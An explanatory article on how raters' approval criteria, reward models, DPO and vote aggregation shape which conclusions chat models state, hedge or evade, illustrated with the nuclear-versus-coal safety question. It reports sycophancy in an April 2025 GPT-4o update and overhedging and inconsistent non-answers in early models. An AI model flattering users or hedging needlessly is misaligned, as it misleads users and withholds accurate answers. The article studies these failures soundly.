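# How raters' approval criteria shape the conclusions language models endorse

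## How do human ratings become a model's answers?

Developers build a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude from a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. The program is a poor assistant without further training, so developers collect judgements about which of its answers are better and train it to give more answers like the preferred ones. The people who make these judgements are called raters. Some are paid contractors, and some are users who click a thumbs-up button. Other language models now do part of the work by grading answers against written criteria.

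An approval criterion is anything that makes a rater prefer one answer to another, written down or not. Most criteria are ordinary, such as clarity and correctness, but raters can also approve or disapprove of an answer's conclusion, or of how confidently the answer states it. When many raters share such a preference, the trained model can end up stating some conclusions flatly, qualifying others and avoiding others, and these differences may not reflect the evidence.

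The example throughout is the question "Is nuclear power safer than coal per unit of energy?" The well-supported answer is yes. Published estimates attribute far more deaths per unit of electricity to coal, mostly through air pollution, even when they include deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. People also have strong feelings about nuclear power, so a rater might well have views on how an assistant should answer.

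### From raw text to comparisons

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text includes both mortality statistics and anti-nuclear pamphlets, and a pretrained model can continue either, so something has to select among the things it can write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that 50% of people hold. A developer may want the model to have learned about the misconception, but does not want it to assert the misconception in 50% of its answers on the subject.

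In supervised tuning, the first stage of selection, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The tuned model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a prompt, and that distribution is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

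Written demonstrations are of limited use because good ones are hard to produce. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, for both people and models, than writing a good one. In the next step, raters therefore only compare answers. For InstructGPT, they did this on about 33,000 prompts.

### What a comparison records

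Suppose the base policy produces three answers to the nuclear question.

- Flat: "Yes. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal, even counting the major accidents."
- Hedged: "Nuclear power may be safer than coal by some measures, though some argue that accidents and long-lived waste make the comparison difficult."
- Evasive: "Energy safety is a complex topic. Both sources have benefits and risks, and it is worth consulting a range of perspectives."

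The flat answer asserts the conclusion, meaning that the model endorses it in its own voice. A model can also report a conclusion, as in "Most comparative studies rank nuclear power as safer than coal", which commits it only to a claim about the studies. It can hedge either an assertion or a report, weakening the commitment by adding "may", "some argue" or a counterargument. Or it can decline to give a conclusion, either openly ("I don't take positions on energy policy") or, like the evasive answer, by discussing the topic without answering the question.

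None of these is a fault in itself. A hedge is warranted when it matches the uncertainty of the evidence. On the nuclear question, estimates of deaths from coal smoke depend on epidemiological modelling, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is not. The hedged answer above expresses doubt about the wrong point. Declining to answer can also be useful. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the tuned models tended to give true but uninformative answers rather than confident false ones, and did so more reliably than GPT-3, the model they were tuned from. Ouyang and colleagues also list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes.

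A rater who picks the hedged answer over the flat one may think the flat answer overstates the evidence. She may dislike nuclear power, or like it and still feel that an assistant should sound balanced on a touchy subject. She may have mistaken length for thoroughness, or guessed at what her employer wanted. Whatever her reason, the dataset records only the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer. Some interfaces let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced those marks to a binary signal before training a reward model on them. InstructGPT's raters also ticked boxes for features such as "expresses opinion" and "expresses moral judgment", but the formula that trained its reward model did not use them.

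An answer can win a comparison and still be wrong, because the rater only judges it better than the other answers shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong. A rater who is shown only a hedged answer and an evasive one, for example, can't choose a direct answer.

### A score that predicts approval

No developer can ask a rater about every answer a model will ever produce. The comparisons therefore go into a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests that dates from 1952:

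P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and P is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. The right-hand side applies the logistic function, often written σ, to the score difference. This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula also gives score differences from votes. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the hedged nuclear answer to the flat one, the best-fitting lead is log(60/40), or about 0.4.

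To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other. This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other and large when it scores much lower. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so nine answers gave 36. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6%. The raters themselves agreed 72.6% of the time, so a reward model had little room to do better.

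The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the nuclear question leaves every predicted preference the same, so no particular score marks an answer as true, or even as good. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, an audit of seven public reward models, claims that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will lead to the same trained model. That seems too strong. Rafailov and colleagues establish the equivalence for scores that differ by an amount depending on the prompt alone. Two reward models can agree on every ranking but disagree about how far apart the scores are, and under the usual training objective those distances affect the trained model.

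### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer has the language model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is preference optimisation. In this form the field calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as finding the policy π that maximises

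E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the base policy. E stands for the average over answers drawn from π, so the first term is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the base policy: it is the average, again over answers drawn from π, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], and it equals zero when the two policies coincide. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A large β makes movement cheap, so the model can go further in pursuit of a high score. (Rafailov and colleagues, like Ouyang and colleagues, use the letter for the weight of the penalty itself, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

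The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers somewhat like those in the comparisons. Without the penalty, training can push the language model toward text that the reward model scores unreliably, or toward a single high-scoring answer.

Neither term depends directly on whether y is true. Truth affects the outcome only through what raters approved and what the base policy was already likely to write. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with tasks in which a program checks the result, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics. If such a reward favours wrong answers, someone has specified it badly. But a reward model that favours agreeable or cautious answers may be working as designed, because the raters' comparisons already favoured them. How much training amplifies a slight preference depends on β and the base policy.

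### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Computing Z(x) is prohibitively expensive, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the score instead:

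r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The Z(x) term is identical in both, so it cancels, and what remains is a quantity to minimise that involves the language model alone:

−log σ((1/β) · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − (1/β) · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the adjustment is largest when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty for moving away from the base policy is still present, but is implicit in the comparison with that policy.

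DPO doesn't change much for the nuclear question. It trains on the same comparisons, so if raters preferred the hedged answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the language model learns that preference directly. An auditor no longer has a separate reward model to query, but she can still recover an implicit score from the ratio of the two probabilities.

### Grading by another model

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. One is constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models since 2023. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes two phases. First, the model criticises and revises its own answers under a list of written principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Then the model produces pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Those choices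 are used to train a reward model, as human choices would be.

Anyone can read a written principle, unlike a rater's hunch, but a judge model still has to decide whether the hedged nuclear answer satisfies a phrase like "be honest," and human preferences can re-enter at that point. Some recent work trains the criteria themselves on human comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model writes a separate grading rubric for each research question and receives a reward when the rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The model is also rewarded for the rubric's format and for its quality as assessed by a judge model, but only the ranking reward comes directly from human comparisons. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar scheme to supportive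 dialogue, with an extra reward when the rubric gives the most weight to the kind of support most common in the preferred response. Training rubrics this way can turn raters' leanings into written rules.

### What current assistants use

Developers outline their training methods but disclose little detail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages for ChatGPT, supervised tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on several reward signals with different weights. Those signals reflect considerations such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour) and whether users like the answers.

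Less is public about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs, along with synthetic data and material from vendors. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning". OpenAI does not state in either document whether the grader is a reward model, a judge model or something else, or whether it used DPO.

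Anthropic is more explicit that it draws on both people and models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text in the training corpus. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses the constitution, a long document on the model's intended values, to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data, and that Anthropic now also trains on documents in line with the constitution and on a more diverse set of environments.

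Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected.

### Where approval and truth come apart

The score predicts approval, which is often a decent guide to truth because raters tend to dislike errors they can spot. On tasks where an answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Approval is a less reliable guide when raters can't spot an error or when they like something else more than accuracy.

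In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (endorsing whatever the user appears to believe, even when it is wrong). Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

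A score can also favour something that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surplus of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" style. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that signal tended to score answers containing either word above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. As mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it. If a preference for caution spreads in the same way, raters who rewarded hedges on open questions may also have caused the model to hedge in its answer about nuclear power. The goblin findings don't establish whether this happened, and unnecessary hedges such as "some argue" are much harder to count than mentions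 of goblins.

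## Who rates the answers, and what are they told to approve?

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political text. They also ranked model answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI's researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. OpenAI was therefore selecting people who judged sensitive material roughly as its researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that training aligned the model with their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

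Nineteen of the raters filled in an anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which is three or four people each. Almost three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a core group of around 30 workers who supplied early data to Anthropic by comparing its model's answers. Half came from Upwork and half from the US workforce of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. When the researchers first looked at who was doing the work, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Of the 28 core workers in Anthropic's survey, 19 were white and 20 had at least a college degree. Anthropic spot-checked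 the workers' writing but didn't screen them for agreement with its researchers. It conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers.

Neither method produced much consensus, given that coin-flipping would yield about 50% agreement. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, while a second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

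Google reported similar limits for LaMDA, a chat model of the same period. Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) had 116 people annotate answers for safety, and they warn in *LaMDA* that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among their crowdworkers. The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys cover age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not political or religious views, so we can't tell from them how many raters disliked nuclear power.

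### Rating work in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular models. A developer contracts with a data company and they agree on instructions, which can be intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might last six weeks, with a delivery every week. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and developers discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was working on sharing aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, but the small surveys from 2022 remain the most detailed account of who these workers are.

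Users are a much larger pool of raters. By January 2024, people in 193 countries could send feedback on ChatGPT's answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). The people who do send it may not be typical users, though. Lambert says some developers train on such feedback and others use it only to compare models.

Agreement among raters hasn't obviously improved. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' agency, researchers had 468 workers from the recruitment site Prolific rate 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. The typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge model, reached 0.58 with the human average. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they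 tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge of the subject.

These workers were helping to validate a benchmark, not train an assistant, but the result suggests why developers like judge models. But the average of several people's scores is steadier than one person's, so a judge model can match the average well without having better judgment than the individuals. It can also match the average while missing what a minority consistently objects to.

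### What the instructions reward

OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave InstructGPT's raters, who were to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The assistant should say that she didn't, rather than hedge with "It's not totally clear". In borderline cases, raters were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That test is reasonable for an email or a summary, but on the nuclear question it may favour caution, since few people expect a customer assistant to settle an argument about energy policy.

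Those instructions governed the final evaluation of the model, where truth and harmlessness usually came before helpfulness. For the training data, OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first and to reward "epistemic humility". Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the humility instruction is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, the model answered that there was no way to predict accurately what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed.

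Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though it told them that "lying isn't helpful". Its longer instructions also warned them to be suspicious of strong factual claims and statistics, which the model often made up. On important or sensitive questions, Anthropic wanted the assistant to be "even more humble" and to recommend expert advice. In a message to its core group of raters, it suggested treating inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as a form of harm.

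These criteria made sense for a model that invented websites, but some of them apply to the form of a claim or the sensitivity of its subject rather than to uncertainty in the evidence. The flat nuclear answer makes a strong factual claim about deaths, on a subject many people would call sensitive. Under these instructions, a careful rater who couldn't check the figures would have had good reasons to prefer the hedged answer, even if the evidence had been twice as strong.

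OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT dealt more explicitly with taking sides. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its higher-level guidance to reviewers, its word for raters. Reviewers were not to favour any political group, and OpenAI called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. It published some of the guidelines on the same day. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT was supposed to describe other people's viewpoints on subjects such as racism without judging one group as good or bad. This guidance rewards balance and the avoidance of offence, but leaves open how a reviewer should treat a question that people argue about even though the evidence largely settles it. The flat answer on nuclear safety breaks the rule if she considers the subject controversial, but is the best of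 the three if she considers it factual.

The guidelines did not always favour caution. A user who asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels was supposed to get one "without qualifiers". But in a test on the blog timboucher.ca (2023), ChatGPT first stated that its programming did not allow it to take a position on a controversial issue like fossil fuels, then offered some arguments, and began its closing remarks with "However". One trial can't show how common this was, but the response looks like what one would expect if the model had learned the general lesson about controversial topics and missed the exception. That would fit OpenAI's explanation at the time that its models generalise from reviewer feedback on a range of examples.

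In May 2024, OpenAI published its rules in one document, the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024). It was meant to guide researchers and raters producing training data, and drew in part on documents OpenAI had already used for that purpose. According to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one of its objectives was that the assistant should reflect well on OpenAI. Protecting the company's reputation often favors accurate answers, since errors are embarrassing, but it can also count against a true answer that would make embarrassing headlines.

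TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that a later revision let ChatGPT engage with more controversial topics, in the name of "intellectual freedom", and relied on neutrality and multiple perspectives to answer complaints about bias. OpenAI had moved from avoiding such subjects towards discussing them evenly. That is an improvement on the evasive answer to the nuclear question, but "multiple perspectives" could still describe the hedged answer.

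Anthropic wrote its early principles for a judge model instead of a person. DeepLearning.AI quotes two of them. One was to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response, with no ranking of those three qualities. The other was not to choose responses that were toxic, racist or sexist.

### A reply fixed in advance

On some subjects the developer decides the answer beforehand. Anthropic's 2022 instructions include a made-up example in which a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant replies that it has three cats and two dogs on its farm and has just asked its son Cody. Anthropic labelled this reply misleading and dishonest. The assistant could show empathy, but it "should not claim to have its own independent life". Anthropic also suggested that core workers ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI.

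This rule is easy to defend, because the model had no son and no farm. The trained model went further than the rule. In a sample answer that Bai and colleagues published, someone asks the model whether it has ever bullied anyone, and it replies that it has no "independent volition" and is incapable of bullying. Whether a language model has anything like volition is a philosophical question that can't be settled by a rule against making up personal details such as pets.

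The same disclaimer appears in answers to questions that aren't about the model itself. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no view. Yet it condemned terrorist attacks outright when asked whether they can be justified, and it firmly endorsed the right of poor citizens to take part in democracy. The longer instructions that Bai and colleagues excerpt contain no rule about political or moral opinions that would explain why the model answered some of these questions and not others. The pattern must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the comparisons in which raters tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful of two replies, since a non-answer is rarely the more harmful one.

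### Rule, reading and rejection

A rater's criterion for approving an answer can come from the written rule, her own interpretation of it, or her worry that her work will be rejected. The recorded comparison doesn't show which.

Raters don't always follow even a clear rule. Anthropic warned its raters to view any web link with great suspicion, since the model could not go online and often made links up. Bai and colleagues still found that raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking, and an answer with a source presumably looked more helpful than one without.

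Vague rules leave raters more room for interpretation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can be consistent, so checking whether raters repeat their own answers won't reveal the difference. People can also find an instruction clear and still understand it differently. In a satisfaction survey at OpenAI, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions had made their task clear, but the raters still disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

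Bai and colleagues describe the usual method of quality control, in which researchers label a small set of examples with "golden" answers and mix them into everyone's work. Raters who want to do well have an incentive to match the golden labels, and newcomers have an incentive to match experienced colleagues. This is harmless for arithmetic, but on the nuclear question, a rater who preferred the unhedged answer might reasonably guess that the golden label was the hedged one and choose that instead. Anthropic found the method hard to apply to open-ended conversations and largely did without it, though it banned a few workers for very poor data. OpenAI's screening test, which had a cutoff for agreement with researchers, created a similar incentive during hiring.

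The evidence for these incentives is much better than the evidence for their effect on particular ratings, and whether raters report what they actually believe is a separate question. Still, the distinction is useful in practice. If raters choose the hedged nuclear answer because a rule rewards humility on sensitive subjects, the developer can rewrite the rule, but a new rule won't do much about raters who are guessing at what the checker wants.

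### How disagreement disappears

The comparisons used to train reward models don't show most of the disagreement among raters. For cost reasons, OpenAI had only one person label most InstructGPT comparisons, so nobody could see whether a second person would have chosen differently. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality, but dropped the ties before training. Anthropic told raters to click near the middle of the scale when two answers were equally good, and left out every comparison marked with the weakest preference.

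Dropping ties is sensible if a tie carries no information, but on a contested question it gives more weight to people with a definite leaning. If a rater thinks the flat and hedged nuclear answers are about equally good, that judgment is discarded, while a rater who strongly dislikes one of them gets a full vote.

The remaining judgments go into a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to disagreement at this point. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as her income, her politics or the instructions she was following. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so it has to combine the choices of people with different hidden contexts.

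Their main theorem is that the Bradley-Terry formula combines them by Borda count, a voting rule usually credited to the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average, over the other answers, of the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a beats b)

The reward model scores one answer higher than another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also include an answer's tie with itself in the count, which doesn't change the order.)

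Suppose 100 raters judge the three nuclear answers. Sixty want a direct answer but will accept a hedged one. The other forty think an assistant should not assert anything about nuclear power.

| Rank | 60 raters | 40 raters |
|---|---|---|
| First | Flat | Hedged |
| Second | Hedged | Evasive |
| Third | Evasive | Flat |

Of the 100 raters, 60 prefer the flat answer to the hedged one and 60 prefer it to the evasive one, so its Borda count, the average of those two shares, is 60%. The hedged answer averages 70%, because 40 raters prefer it to the flat answer and all 100 prefer it to the evasive one. The evasive answer averages 20%. The reward model therefore gives the hedged answer the highest score, although most raters put the flat answer first.

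The scores also mispredict the votes. Fitting the formula to these votes puts the hedged answer about 0.3 above the flat one, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer it, but 40% do. The formula has only two score differences to match three sets of votes, so it can't match them all exactly. Raters unanimously preferred the hedged answer to the evasive one, which raises the hedged answer's score.

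Without the evasive answer, the result reverses, and the flat answer wins the two-way comparison by 60 to 40. So an answer that nobody ranks first can determine which of the others wins. Developers usually collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, so a model that often produces evasive answers can make its own hedged answers look better.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it among the known defects that this kind of training inherits from Borda-like rules. These rules tend to favour answers that few people rank last, and on a divisive question a hedged answer is often one of those. They would count against the hedged answer if most people hated hedging and disagreed about whether the flat or the evasive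 answer was better.

A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives the minority of information they need to pay for college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't conclude that strong feelings should always count for more, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

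Averaging works when disagreement is just noise that affects every answer alike, for example because raters are tired or careless. The Borda order then matches the order of average benefit. The two orders can differ when disagreement depends on the answer, as it would if 40 raters objected to any flat statement about nuclear power but not to the other two answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real ratings from Anthropic's data. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half they judged which answer was more harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model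 trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the combined model. The combined model's training data did not record which instruction each rater had been following, so the model blended the two criteria.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from limited data and generalise from one prompt to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds an objection from Dai and Fleisig (2024) that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes while developers are still collecting ratings. The Borda result is probably best read as a guide to the direction of the averaging's effect, not as a forecast of any particular score.

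Under Borda count, a voter can sometimes help her favourite by misreporting the rest of her ranking. If the 60 raters in the example had falsely put the hedged answer last, the flat answer would have won with 60%, against 50% for the evasive answer and 40% for the hedged one. A contractor who sees a handful of answers at a time can't plan this, but an organised group of users might be able to.

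## Do ratings show what raters believe or what they think is acceptable?

Researchers have to infer a rater's reasons from what would make her choose differently, because a comparison doesn't record them. When she picks the hedged nuclear answer, her choice may reflect any of four things, including a view she formed only when she saw the answers.

| What the rating records | What would change it |
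|---|---|
| Her belief about the answers | New evidence, such as mortality figures |
| Her idea of what is respectable to approve | Who can see her choice |
| An instruction she obeyed | A rewritten instruction |
| No settled view | Wording, order, or the other answers on the screen |

Real ratings probably reflect both what raters believe and what they think is acceptable. A rater can mildly prefer an unhedged answer, worry slightly about being criticized for approving it, and remember a line in the guidelines about balance.

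### Looking good and hiding a preference

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that others will view favourably. People over-report good behaviour, for example, and under-report drug use. In 1960, Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a questionnaire to measure this bias. Its 33 statements describe conduct that is either admirable but rare or frowned on but common, so a person who claims to always behave well is probably exaggerating. Delroy Paulhus later separated impression management, which is aimed at an audience, from self-deception, in which the person believes the flattering answer.

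On the nuclear question, the theory predicts that raters will lean towards whichever answer reflects well on them. A rater who wants to seem fair-minded may choose the hedged answer while privately thinking the flat one is right. Another who wants to seem scientifically literate may approve the flat answer despite privately distrusting nuclear power. The lean should be strongest when the subject is touchy and someone can connect the choice to the rater, and it should mostly disappear on uncontroversial questions, such as the boiling point of water.

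The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived public pressure, and developed the idea in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Someone who falsifies a preference knows what she wants and expresses a different preference. This differs from self-censorship, which is only keeping quiet, and from tactical voting in a secret ballot, where there is no audience to please. A rater who picks the hedged answer because her instructions ask for balance isn't falsifying her preference either, because her employer asked her to apply those instructions, not to report her own view.

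In Kuran's account, a person weighs the reputational reward of a public position against the discomfort of betraying her private one, which grows with the distance between the two positions. So a rater who slightly prefers the flat answer should switch easily, while a nuclear engineer who finds the hedge absurd should resist. People also differ in how much pressure they can resist, and the pressure depends on what everyone else appears to think. If most raters privately prefer the flat answer but each assumes that the others want a hedge, the comparisons could show a consensus for the hedge that hardly anyone holds.

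Kuran adds that people who feign a preference usually have to feign some knowledge as well, because a public position needs supporting reasons. This could matter where raters write explanations or model answers. A rater defending a hedge she doesn't believe in might write that nuclear waste makes the comparison unclear, and the developer would then train the model on a reason she gave only to justify the hedge.

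### Ratings with no settled view behind them

Both theories assume that the rater has a view to shade or conceal. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption, and sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.
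- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries some information, but a different wording might have produced a different preference.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading the scale.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and predicts what the person actually does.

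They looked for these types in two research datasets. In the first, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the replies. In the second, described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people used their own values and judgment to score the same 150 requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The PluriHarms participants rated requests a user might make rather than model answers, so the results bear only indirectly on comparisons like the nuclear one.

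Ghafouri and colleagues first searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent by this measure. That overstates the inconsistency, because some of the paired requests differed in how harmful they were. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, roughly 106 of the 240 pairs differed in the direction the researchers expected. For PRISM, the main table gives a rate of 20%, but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 55%, so neither figure deserves much weight.

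Three PluriHarms pairs that they judged equivalent in meaning give cleaner evidence. On these, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The results differed by subject:

| Subject of the two requests | Mean scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48 and 49 | 22% |
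| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Many individuals scored the two requests in the security pair differently, but the differences cancelled out and the average barely moved. In the reactor pair, the request that mentioned ignoring alarms scored higher overall than the one that mentioned maximising power output, and one person gave them 100 and 0 respectively. Hiring more raters would fix the instability in individual scores but not a shift in the average. However, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably have read more malice into one reactor request than the other.

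Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same message. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The hedged nuclear answer could also look balanced or evasive, so a rater could reward it one day and mark it down another without changing her view of nuclear power.

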